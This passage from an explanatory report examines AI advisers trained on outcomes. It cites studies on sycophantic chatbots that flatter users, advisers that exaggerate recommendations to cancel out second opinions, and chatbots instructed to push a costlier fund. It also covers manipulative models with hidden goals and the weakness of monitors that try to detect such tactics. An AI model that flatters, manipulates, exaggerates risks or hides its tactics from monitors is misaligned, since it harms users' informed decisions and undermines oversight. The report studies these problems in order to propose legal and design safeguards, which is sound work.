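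They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The AI either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to do something about the conflict, such as apologise. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Across the experiments that compared trust in the two kinds of AI, people trusted the flattering one 6% to 9% more.

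This is good evidence that flattery can build trust even when the advice is no better. The size of the effect is less certain, because the study had no neutral AI for comparison and some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they kept coming back for months.

In another of the experiments, people read identical replies that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. People can therefore report low trust in an adviser and still be influenced.

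These results also undermine an assumption in Oberman's model, that an adviser must give up some approval to build reliance. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. If flattery raises approval immediately, then *c*, the approval given up, is negative, and cultivating reliance increases the adviser's reward at any discount factor, even in a one-round session. Neither a reset nor ignoring later rewards would remove the incentive.

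A standard reward model may not remove disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They invented 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude write 32 replies to each. As the reward model picked the best reply from larger and larger sets, the share of disempowering replies among its picks hardly changed. For the conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a reward based on outcomes could do better if it measured something that flattery damages, such as whether the two people were on good terms a month later.

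### Competition and checking

Competition between advisers should weaken the incentive if users can tell which one gives better advice. But if users choose the adviser they most enjoy talking to, competition makes the problem worse. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and return for more. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to the quality of advice for the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study. Publishing each adviser's long-term results would help, though it would also favour advisers that get good results by frightening people.

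Checking reduces reliance more directly. In Oberman's model, it would act like making reliance fade faster. With the example's numbers and a discount factor of 0.95, building reliance is no longer worthwhile once it fades by about 5% a round. A patient who looks up the exaggerated warning and finds it is false might lose trust much faster than that. But if she looks up the accurate figure, "one fifth", she may trust the adviser more.

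People also become worse at checking advice as they rely on an adviser more. A driver who always follows a navigation app, for example, may lose the ability to plan a route. Few patients can assess a drug trial at all, which is one reason the law places special duties on some of the people who advise them. Developers could do some of the checking by measuring how often users follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. If both rates rise together, the adviser is probably making users rely on it more without giving them good reason to.

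### Second opinions

An adviser can respond to a client's use of second opinions, which makes them a less easy remedy than they seem. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a human or AI adviser whose client sometimes also consults a chatbot. The adviser wants the client's decision to be as close as possible to a target. Her decision is a weighted average of her own view, the adviser's recommendation and, if she consults it, the chatbot's. The adviser can spend resources to increase the weight she gives its recommendation, for example by obtaining a certificate or making its advice easier to understand.

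Suppose a patient would otherwise walk for 20 minutes a day, and an adviser wants her to walk for 60 and recommends 60. If she gives her own view and the adviser's equal weight, she decides on 40 minutes, which is 20 short of the target. If the adviser uses resources to triple the weight she gives its view, she decides on 50, which is 10 short. In the table, the chatbot's opinion has the same weight as her own.

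| Chatbot's recommendation | Minutes short of target before the adviser invests in trust | Minutes short afterwards | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | 20 | 10 | 300 |
| 60 minutes | 13.3 | 8 | 114 |
| 20 minutes | 26.7 | 16 | 455 |

The adviser invests in being trusted whenever this costs less than the expected fall in squared error. If a chatbot agrees with the adviser, trust is less valuable to the adviser because the patient is already closer to the target. Trust becomes more valuable when the chatbot contradicts the adviser, so the second opinions that would do most to correct a biased adviser also give it more reason to spend money on being trusted.

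Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an adviser that can't buy trust but can change its recommendation. It can predict the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, then exaggerate its own recommendation to cancel that answer out. If the patient never asks the chatbot, the adviser recommends 100 minutes, which averages with her own 20 to give 60. If she always asks and the chatbot recommends 20, the adviser recommends 140, and she still decides on 60.

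The patient is hardest to steer if she asks the chatbot about 60% of the time and the adviser can't tell when she has. The adviser's best recommendation is then 116 minutes, and she decides on 68 minutes if she hasn't asked the chatbot and 52 if she has. This assumes she takes the adviser's recommendation at face value. In practice, a patient told to walk for nearly two hours a day might well stop trusting the adviser.

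A doctor who knows the patient would be a better source of a second opinion than a popular chatbot, because the AI adviser can't find out in advance what the doctor will say. The chatbot may also share the adviser's faults, so if a patient asks both whether she was right to stop taking her pills, both may say yes.

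## Duties of advisers who have a stake in the result

Few clients can check the work of a lawyer or a fund manager. When people depend on an adviser's judgment in this way, the law often imposes a fiduciary duty, a duty to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. Courts have long applied this duty to human advisers who, like an AI trained on outcomes, gain when people follow their advice.

### Loyalty, care and the ban on lying

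The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, explains what investment advisers owe their clients in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). The duty of care requires advice that is in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers from putting their own interests first. They must remove any conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

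A fiduciary has to volunteer the facts that matter and take reasonable care not to mislead. A ban on lying requires much less. Sunstein explains in *Manipulation* that liars say something they don't believe in order to make someone else believe it. An adviser who repeats a falsehood in good faith is therefore not lying, and neither is one who tells a patient the relative change in a risk ("one fifth") but leaves out the absolute change ("1.4 percentage points"). Either adviser could still be in breach of a fiduciary's duties.

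The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963), applied the duty of disclosure to an investment newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, its publisher bought shares, recommended them soon after as long-term investments, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It did not tell subscribers about these trades. The lower courts had refused to order disclosure because the SEC had not shown that the publisher meant to harm its clients or that any of them had lost money.

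The Supreme Court ruled that the SEC didn't have to show either. It also rejected the defence that the publisher honestly believed its advice was sound. An adviser who profits from the market's reaction to a recommendation may "consciously or unconsciously" favour shares whose price will jump briefly rather than shares that will do well for years. In the Court's view, judges shouldn't have to determine an adviser's motives before protecting clients.

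This reasoning applies well to AI advisers, whose motives are even harder to establish. The newsletter also resembles the forecaster that gained by causing a bank run, since both profited from their readers' reactions. But the SEC had asked only for disclosure, so the publisher could go on trading as long as it told its subscribers.

### How far a share in success aligns interests

An obvious remedy for disloyalty is to pay advisers more when their clients do well, as estate agents are when they earn a percentage of the sale price. In *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2005) compared the homes that agents near Chicago sold for clients with the homes they sold for themselves. After adjusting for house characteristics, they found that agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

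Real estate agents sell their own houses for about 3.7% more than comparable houses they sell for clients, a difference of $11,100 on a $300,000 house. The selling agent keeps only 1.5% of the price, according to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. An agent who held out for the higher price would therefore earn about $167 more, while most of the $11,100 would go to the owner. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the houses that the data missed, but it was larger where agents had a greater information advantage, as expected if agents exploit that advantage.

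Lawyers who work for a contingent fee receive a share of what the client wins, and nothing if the client loses. In an example from Calandrillo et al. (2024), a client has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 at trial. The lawyer takes a third of any payment and would spend $15,000 on the trial. Suppose the other side offers $30,000 to settle.

| | Client expects | Lawyer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
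| Go to trial | $40,000 | $20,000 − $15,000 = $5,000 |

The lawyer does better by settling for anything above $15,000, but the client needs more than $60,000 to do better. The client has the final say and may reasonably prefer guaranteed money to a gamble, so some settlements below $60,000 suit both of them. However, the client's estimate of the odds probably comes from the lawyer.

The lawyer prefers a guaranteed result because she pays for the trial. An adviser who shares a client's gains but not the losses prefers risk. Suppose an adviser takes 20% of any gain on a $100,000 account. A safe investment gains $5,000, which pays the adviser $1,000. A gamble that is equally likely to gain or lose $30,000 pays the adviser $3,000 on average, while the client loses an average of $3,000 after the fee.

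An outcome reward for an AI adviser can go wrong in the same ways. The blood-pressure adviser's reward doesn't measure drowsiness or strokes that happen years after the six-month reading, so the adviser gains nothing from preventing them. A patient who narrowly misses the target counts the same as one who has a stroke before the reading, so the adviser has too little reason to avoid a drug with a small risk of disaster.

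### Stakes that the law restricts

US rules treat these payments differently, depending on how they might distort the advice.

| Payment | US rule | Risk to loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| A share of investment gains | Generally banned for registered advisers, with exceptions | Gambling with the client's money |
| A fee that rises and falls with performance | Allowed for investment companies and some large accounts | Smaller, because poor results also cost the adviser |
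| A share of an injury award | Allowed, with a written agreement | Settling too early |
| A fee for securing a divorce | Banned under model rules for lawyers | Discouraging reconciliation |
| A fee for an acquittal | Banned in every state | Advising against a reasonable plea bargain |

Congress restricted performance fees for investment advisers in 1940. *Performance Based Advisory Compensation* (1992), a report by SEC staff, explains that the restriction came more from concern about the nature of these fees than from evidence of abuse. One concern was that an adviser could tell some clients to buy a share and others to sell it. If two clients each bet $100,000 in opposite directions and the price moves 10% either way, one gains $10,000 and, at a 20% fee, owes the adviser $2,000. An AI adviser with millions of users would be well placed to do this.

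In 1970 Congress allowed a symmetrical version called a fulcrum fee. Under the U.S. Code, an adviser earns a base fee for matching an index or similar benchmark, more for beating it and less for falling short. In the gambling example, if the benchmark is zero gain and the adviser's fee falls by 20% of any loss, the gamble adds nothing to the adviser's expected pay, while the safe investment adds $1,000.

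Wealthy clients may agree to ordinary performance fees, because the SEC presumes that they depend less on the law's protection. Honigman's *Updated "Qualified Client" Inflation Adjusted Thresholds* (2026) gives the new thresholds as $1.4 million under the adviser's management or a net worth of $2.7 million. They took effect on June 29, 2026, according to *SEC Raises "Qualified Client" Thresholds Under Rule 205-3* (Russ, 2026). It is still unclear how much harm the fees do. When the SEC relaxed its rules in *Exemption To Allow Investment Advisers To Charge Fees* (1998), it acknowledged that the arguments on both sides were inconclusive.

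The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, part of its model rules for lawyers, forbids fees that depend on securing a divorce or on the amount of alimony. Calandrillo et al. explain that a lawyer with such a fee might encourage a couple to divorce when they could have reconciled.

The model rules also forbid contingent fees for criminal defence. The New York County Lawyers' Association's *Ethics Opinion 714* warns that a lawyer might avoid a plea bargain to go to trial and collect the fee. *The Case for Contingent Fees in Presidential Pardons* (Barr, 2025) adds that the lawyer might not ask the judge to let the jury consider a lesser offence. Suppose a defendant can plead guilty and serve one year, or go to trial with a 30% chance of acquittal and otherwise serve ten years. The trial means seven years in prison on average. A lawyer who earns $50,000 only for an acquittal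 expects $15,000 from the trial and nothing from the plea.

In *Contingent Fees and Criminal Cases*, Karlan (1993) questions the usual case for this ban. But the divorce and acquittal rules are the closest parallels to rewarding an AI when people follow its advice. In each case, the adviser earns more if the client makes one choice, although the client is entitled to make the other.

Removing an adviser's stake in the result doesn't guarantee loyalty. Calandrillo et al. point out that lawyers who bill by the hour gain by doing unnecessary work. A company that charges for each message to its AI adviser would similarly gain from longer conversations.

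### A chatbot with a fund to sell

In the University of Bayreuth working paper *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested chatbots that had a product to promote. In their online experiment, 2,300 people acting as investors decided how much to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index.

One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. Ignoring changes in the index, someone who invested 100 units would keep 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second. For an investment of 45 units, the first fund was better, at 39.1 against 37.8. Because both funds followed the same index, market changes could not affect which was better, so the researchers had a much clearer standard for good advice than most real decisions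 allow.

The table shows how many investors chose the better fund. Without advice, 64% did.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, with the bank's possible interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Financial professional on commission | 82% | 38% |

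The chatbots used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. When the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad recommendations came from the instruction to promote a fund rather than from an inability to compare fees. Among investors for whom the second fund was better, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the first fund.

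The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than ordinary people paid on commission. The comparison with professionals is less certain because that group was small, and the difference was not statistically significant when both promoted the worse fund. Like the manipulative agents in earlier experiments, these chatbots were following instructions rather than responding to a reward for the outcome.

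Greubel and colleagues suggest a simple check on disloyal advice. A firm shouldn't recommend a product that offers the same benefits as another and never pays more, unless the firm documents a reason specific to the client. This would catch a bad recommendation whether it came from an instruction, a training reward or a mistake. But it wouldn't help a patient choose between a stronger drug that causes drowsiness and a milder one that doesn't, because neither is better for everyone.

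### Who owes the duty

An AI system can't pay compensation or answer to a court, so a misled client would have nobody to sue if the duty fell only on the system. The realistic candidates for bearing the duty are the deployer, such as a bank or clinic that offers the advice, and the developer that trained the system.

Greubel and colleagues explain that a firm in the EU whose chatbot uses a customer's circumstances to recommend a fund must generally act in that customer's best interests, manage conflicts of interest and assess whether the fund is suitable. Automating the advice doesn't reduce these duties. EU law also forbids firms to give staff incentives to recommend one product when another would better meet the client's needs. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to apply a comparable limit to chatbots programmed to favour a product. That limit could sensibly cover training rewards too,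 since they resemble staff bonuses even more closely than instructions do.

Developers of general-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into this framework. They may choose the training reward that makes a chatbot a disloyal adviser, but they have no professional relationship with the person who asks it about a divorce or a pension. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries". Companies that collect sensitive information from people who can't easily monitor them would owe those people duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. They could still make money from their users in ways that don't betray their trust.

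Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders. If a company earns money by holding people's attention and selling advertisements, loyalty to users would often mean giving up profit. Khan and Pozen therefore doubted that such a company could serve both groups faithfully. They also worried that the proposal would distract lawmakers from structural remedies, such as limiting the power of dominant companies.

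Balkin replied that directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to pursue profit within that limit, just as they do under other laws. This is a good answer to the legal conflict, but the financial conflict remains. A company that earned more from advisers that flatter users would still have a reason to interpret loyalty as narrowly as the courts allowed.

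Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, offer a procedure for designing and auditing AI systems that have to meet these duties:

1. Understand the context in which the system will operate.
2. Identify its principals, the people it must serve.
3. Assess their best interests.
4. Make the system loyal to those interests.
5. Make it careful in a way that suits the context.

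The blood-pressure adviser is used by a clinic whose pay may depend on its patients' readings. The adviser's principals are the patients, whose best interests include staying alert at work as well as avoiding a stroke. The duty of loyalty would rule out rewarding the adviser based only on the readings that determine the clinic's pay. The duty of care would include testing whether patients understand the adviser's messages before the clinic relies on them.

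The procedure helps expose a reward that serves the wrong person, but it may not stop an adviser from frightening a patient for her own good. To prevent that, designers would have to treat her ability to make an informed choice as one of her interests, along with her health.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes extending fiduciary standards to conversational AI generally, which would cover many conversations in which nobody has hired a professional adviser. People discuss their mental health and finances with systems designed to seem human, and Erickson argues that the standard of care should match the systems' capabilities and access to private information.

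### Manipulation that nobody intended

Existing US law on investment advice could cover some manipulation that an AI adviser learns without anyone intending it. The SEC says advisers can violate one of the main antifraud provisions through simple negligence, although another requires intent to deceive. An investment firm that carelessly deployed a misleading AI could therefore break the law without meaning to mislead anyone.

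The EU's AI Act has a broader ban on manipulative AI, which has applied since February 2025. It covers selling or supplying such a system as well as using one. The table shows how the ban's conditions apply to the exaggerated warning about blood pressure.

| Condition | Exaggerated warning |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Met, because the warning overstates the risk |
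| The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Probably met for patients who believe it |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Met for at least 80 of the 500 who take the drug, compared with the plain explanation |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Doubtful for most patients |

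The EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques could cover an adviser trained on outcomes, even if nobody designed it to manipulate. The Act refers to a system's "objective" or "effect", and according to its introductory text, the provider or deployer need not intend significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques without any human intending it, and mention training on human feedback as one way this could happen.

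The harm condition is a much larger obstacle. A low-risk patient who takes an unnecessary pill may suffer only mild side effects, and a high-risk patient may benefit. Under the guidelines, the severity, scale and duration of harm matter, as does the vulnerability of the people affected, so a widely used adviser would face more scrutiny. Still, an adviser could manipulate many people without significantly harming any of them. In the Bayreuth experiment, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 100 units only about 2% of the fund's final value.

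The Act's other protections don't fill this gap. Greubel and colleagues note that the Act doesn't expressly list personalised investment advice as a high-risk use. Since August 2026, companies have generally had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but this doesn't reveal whose interests the AI serves.

A narrower Texas ban, in effect since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI in a way intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It would probably not cover an adviser that learned to encourage these from its reward if no person had intended it.

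In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for technology that brokers and investment advisers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, regardless of the firm's intent. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough.

The SEC's proposed rule would have covered an AI that learned to promote funds that were profitable for the firm, even if nobody had told it to. It might not have covered an AI that frightened clients into good investments, because the clients' interests and the firm's could then coincide. Critics thought the rule's definition of technology was so broad that it could include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

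In *Manipulation as Theft*, Sunstein defends a moral right not to be manipulated but warns that a general legal right could be vague and too broad. He would begin by prohibiting particular practices, especially those that amount to taking people's money without their real consent. Hidden fees are a natural target. One example in his *Manipulation* is a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory charges.

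How lawmakers write such a right would determine whether it covers unintentional manipulation. If they require trickery in the ordinary sense, a company could reply that it only asked its AI to improve results. Lawmakers could avoid that argument by banning a particular practice, such as advertising a drug's relative benefit without its absolute benefit. An adviser that gave only the relative benefit, "one fifth," would then break the rule, whether a marketing department had chosen the figure or the adviser had learned that it worked.

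## Disclosure and consent to being influenced

Fiduciaries may keep some conflicts of interest if their clients give informed consent. In medical ethics, informed consent requires that a patient has and understands the relevant information. She must also decide voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation, and be able to refuse.

An AI adviser can undermine each of these conditions. The exaggerated warning gives a patient false information, and "one fifth" on its own may leave him with a poor understanding of how much the drug would help. Hourly texts can wear him down until his choice is hardly voluntary, even if he understands the drug. A clinic that treats only people who use its AI adviser makes the adviser very hard to refuse.

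According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation makes consent invalid. So an adviser rewarded for results shouldn't itself ask patients to consent to its influence, because it would learn to use whatever wording got the most people to agree.

### A doctor with a stake in his patient's cells

In 1976 John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center with a rare leukemia, and his doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. Moore later alleged that before the operation Golde had arranged, without telling him, to use parts of the spleen for research. For years afterwards Moore travelled from Seattle to give samples of blood, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde said his health required it. Meanwhile, the university patented a cell line grown from Moore's cells. One company gave Golde rights to 75,000 of its shares and agreed to pay him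 and the university at least $330,000.

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California ruled that Moore could sue his doctor, Golde, for failing to disclose his research and financial interests. A doctor who asks for consent must disclose any personal research or financial interest that is unrelated to the patient's health but could influence his medical judgment, even if the treatment has a sound medical purpose. The Court accepted that such a disclosure might distract patients from their health, but it didn't think doctors should have unlimited discretion to withhold it.

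Golde argued that research on cells he had already removed could not harm the patient. The Court agreed only for a doctor who has no research plans when he recommends the procedure. If he already has them, they may influence his recommendation. The same distinction applies to an AI adviser. If a clinic decides to study its patients' readings after the adviser has finished, the study can't have changed the advice. But if developers trained the adviser with a reward based on earlier patients' readings, that reward has shaped its advice before it sends a new patient anything.

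Read strictly, the rule in *Moore* might not cover that reward, because blood pressure is hardly unrelated to health. It would more clearly cover a doctor's bonus for good readings. Still, a reasonable patient would want to know about both, since either could favour advice that ignores what she cares about. A clinic could tell her:

> We trained this adviser on whether earlier patients reached their blood-pressure target. The training did not account for side effects or whether patients understood their choice. The clinic earns more if you reach the target. You can talk to a nurse instead.

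This is much more useful than "You are talking to an AI", but it may still omit the most important fact. Golde knew about his own plans, whereas a clinic may know the adviser's reward without knowing that the adviser has learned to exaggerate. The clinic would have to test the adviser before it could disclose that.

The Court also held that only Golde, as Moore's doctor, owed him this duty. The university and the companies could be liable only through Golde. An AI developer is in a similar position to those companies, so a doctor might have to disclose a reward that the developer chose and never described to her. Clinics could require developers to describe the reward in their contracts.

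The disclosure shouldn't go in the middle of a long consent form. Boozang, Coleman and Greenwood, in *An Argument Against Embedding Conflicts of Interest Disclosures in Informed Consent*, point out that people joining clinical trials already receive too much information. They want researchers to disclose conflicts separately, and they think transparency isn't enough when a conflict is serious.

### Asking for a push

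So far, the patient has consented to advice from someone with a stake in the result. She might also consent to the influence itself, as people do when they hire a coach to make them train on days they would rather stay in bed. Carroll and colleagues' numbers gave no way to distinguish Diana, who is glad afterwards that an AI nudged her to exercise, from Bob, whom an AI converted to conspiracy theories. Their cases differ in consent if Diana asked for the nudge in advance and Bob never asked to be influenced.

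A mandate for influence has to specify the goal. "Get my blood pressure down" might let an adviser push a stronger drug that causes drowsiness on someone who has to stay alert at work, while "help me take the pill I've chosen" would not. The mandate also has to list the permitted methods, since someone who agrees to reminders hasn't agreed to be made to feel guilty. It needs an end date, because the person's wishes may change and she may come to rely on the adviser too much to question it. She must also be able to leave without having to persuade the adviser. The mandate has to specify who may change it, because an adviser that can propose new terms could talk her into less restrictive ones.

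For the blood-pressure adviser, a patient might sign this:

> I have decided to take this drug, and for the next three months I want help taking it every morning. The adviser may send me two texts a day. It may remind me of my own reasons, and of my risk with and without the drug, using accurate figures. It may not exaggerate, try to make me feel guilty or contact my family. If I write "stop", it must stop at once. Only I can change these terms, by talking to the nurse, and the adviser may not suggest changes.

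The exaggerated warning breaks this mandate because it is inaccurate and because it pushes people to start the drug, whereas this patient asked for help only after deciding to take it. "One fifth" on its own also breaks it, because she asked for her risk both with and without the drug. The two daily texts are fine, although they might count as nagging if she had never asked for them.

The clinic would still have to enforce the mandate, since a reward for results favours the warning by 500 to 420. If the clinic withheld the adviser's reward for each patient whose messages it caught breaking the terms, it would need to catch more than 16% of the warnings before the plain explanation earned the adviser more.

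### Methods that work only when unnoticed

The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a kind of manipulation that succeeds "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. Asking for consent at the time would make it fail. If an AI adviser asks, "May I exaggerate your risk now?", the patient won't believe the next thing it tells her.

A patient could instead consent in advance to a method of influence, without knowing when the adviser will use it. Volunteers in drug trials do something similar when they agree that they may get a placebo and won't find out until later. The patient could agree that the adviser may try different hours and themes for its reminders and keep whatever works best on her. She may not realize why Tuesday's text arrived at seven, but the timing doesn't mislead her about anything she has to decide.

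Exaggeration is much harder to consent to. Suppose a patient signs a mandate that reads, "Frighten me if you have to, even if it isn't true." She then has to decide about a drug based on a false risk, and her consent to being misled doesn't give her the information she needs to consent to the drug. She also can't tell when the adviser has gone further than she agreed, so she won't know when to opt out. And once she knows that some warnings are exaggerated, she may ignore an accurate one about chest pain.

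Consent is a stronger justification for influence when the person has already made an informed decision. A patient who has chosen an operation, knowing that 10% of patients die, might ask her surgeon to talk only about the 90% who survive because it keeps her calm. If an AI adviser used hidden methods for a similar purpose, a nurse should be able to read its messages at any time, and the patient should see the full record when the arrangement ends.

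### Advisers who disclosed their conflicts

Consent to a conflict of interest protects people only if they can use what they learn. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave people worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. In it, 147 students played either advisers or clients. The clients guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each adviser examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for a client. Some advisers earned more when the client's guess was accurate, and others when it was too high.

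| What raised the adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess | Average error | Client's pay per jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advisers' estimates by $4.00, but the gap between those estimates and clients' guesses grew by only about $2.50. Clients' errors grew and their pay fell, though the fall in pay was just short of statistical significance.

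The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average guess of clients who learned of the conflict was almost exactly right, even though their individual guesses were the least accurate. Honest advisers had tended to guess too low, so some of the inflated advice was more accurate by chance. Cain therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Clients kept the same adviser for four rounds, and the advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Clients discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure had a similar effect on earnings.

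*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, or they may exaggerate more because they expect the client to discount what they say. An AI adviser can learn the second response without feeling guilt. Suppose it gets the best results when patients believe they have a 60% risk of a stroke. If a disclosure leads patients to discount any risk the AI states by a third, training will favour stating 90%.

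Clients discount advice too little partly because a number is hard to ignore. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high did not significantly change how much it influenced their answers.

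Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure clients to follow advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could refuse without the adviser seeing. People may find it easier to refuse a chatbot's advice, but a patient whose doctor recommended the chatbot could still feel awkward about refusing.

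Other researchers have had better results with disclosure. Cain and Banker report that Koch and Schmidt found it reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers had reputations to protect, and that Church and Kuang found it helped when clients could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any estimate outside it was a lie. Real advisers are often biased without realising it, and their clients can't tell bad advice from bad luck. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is a good one. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars to study advisers with reputations at stake, but they concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

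AI advice falls somewhere between these experiments. A clinic can keep every message and compare it with the medical evidence, so it could catch and punish the exaggerated warning, much as clients in Church and Kuang's experiment punished bad advice. But this check would not catch "one fifth", because that figure matches the evidence.

### Disclosing that an AI is steering

Telling people only that an AI wrote the advice seems to do little to reduce its influence. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) studied 1,572 people in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*. Participants who rolled a die in private could earn more by overstating the result. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who got no advice reported 4.22 on average, and those who read advice encouraging dishonesty from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reported 4.99. Knowing that an AI had written the advice did not significantly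 reduce its effect. Participants may have welcomed an excuse to earn more, so the result might not apply to advice they would rather not hear. They also weren't told what the advice's author stood to gain.

A more specific disclosure may still come too late. *The Illusion of Choice*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested AI systems that look up documents before answering. The researchers planted misleading documents and told the systems to slant how they presented the evidence, which cut the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people who had used a manipulated system recognised the manipulation. After seeing new evidence, 40% of people corrected their decision, compared with 93% of AI agents doing the same task.

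People also wrongly suspected manipulation 30% of the time. If these rates held for 1,000 users, 100 of whom had a manipulative adviser, 60 of those 100 would recognise the manipulation, but 270 of the other 900 would suspect an honest adviser. Of the 330 suspicions, about four in five would be wrong.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an October 2026 paper, reports the best result so far, using a chat interface that points out manipulation as it happens. 488 Americans asked for advice from a Google model that had a hidden, harmful goal. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, their interface tagged manipulative replies, and they could open a tag to see the exact words, the tactic and the goal it might serve. On a scale from 0 to 100, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the harmful view among people without the interface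 and 3.3 points among those with it.

About 40% of messages from users of the interface still showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. Users' intention to follow the advice also fell less than their trust in the AI's intentions. Both groups talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether such warnings would discourage people from following honest advice.

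The main limitation is that the researchers told the AI to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface based its warnings on that choice. When they tried to detect tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier agreed with human raters barely more than chance would predict, and the raters agreed only moderately with each other. An adviser that has learned from its reward that "one fifth" works may never write down a tactic for an interface to read.

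### Disclosure without a duty of loyalty

Justice Stanley Mosk of the Supreme Court of California agreed that Golde should have disclosed his interests, but called the right to sue over it "largely illusory". Mosk explained that to win, a patient must show that he would have refused the treatment if he had known, and that no reasonably prudent person would have accepted it. Moore needed the operation, so he could hardly show either. The response in another of the court's opinions was that Moore might still win a claim over the later procedures if he would have refused some of them.

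Patients who sued over an adviser's undisclosed reward could face the same difficulty. At least 80 of the 500 people who took the drug after the exaggerated warning would have refused it after a plain explanation. But 420 of the 1,000 would have accepted it after the plain explanation, so the 80 could hardly argue that no reasonable person would have done so.

Mosk also objected that disclosure gives a patient only the power to refuse. Someone who learns how a clinic trained its adviser can stop using it, but she can't improve its advice. If every clinic nearby uses the same adviser, a patient who refuses it has to go without one.

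Disclosure is still worth requiring, because nobody can give informed consent to a conflict they don't know about, and because doctors and regulators can act on information that patients can't use. But disclosure alone leaves patients to work out how far the adviser's reward has distorted its advice, and the clients in the coin-jar experiment did this badly. Cain and Banker worry that relying on disclosure could also replace efforts to reduce the conflicts. Under a duty of loyalty, a clinic that found its adviser frightening patients with false risks would have to stop the practice, even if every patient had read about the reward and agreed to it.
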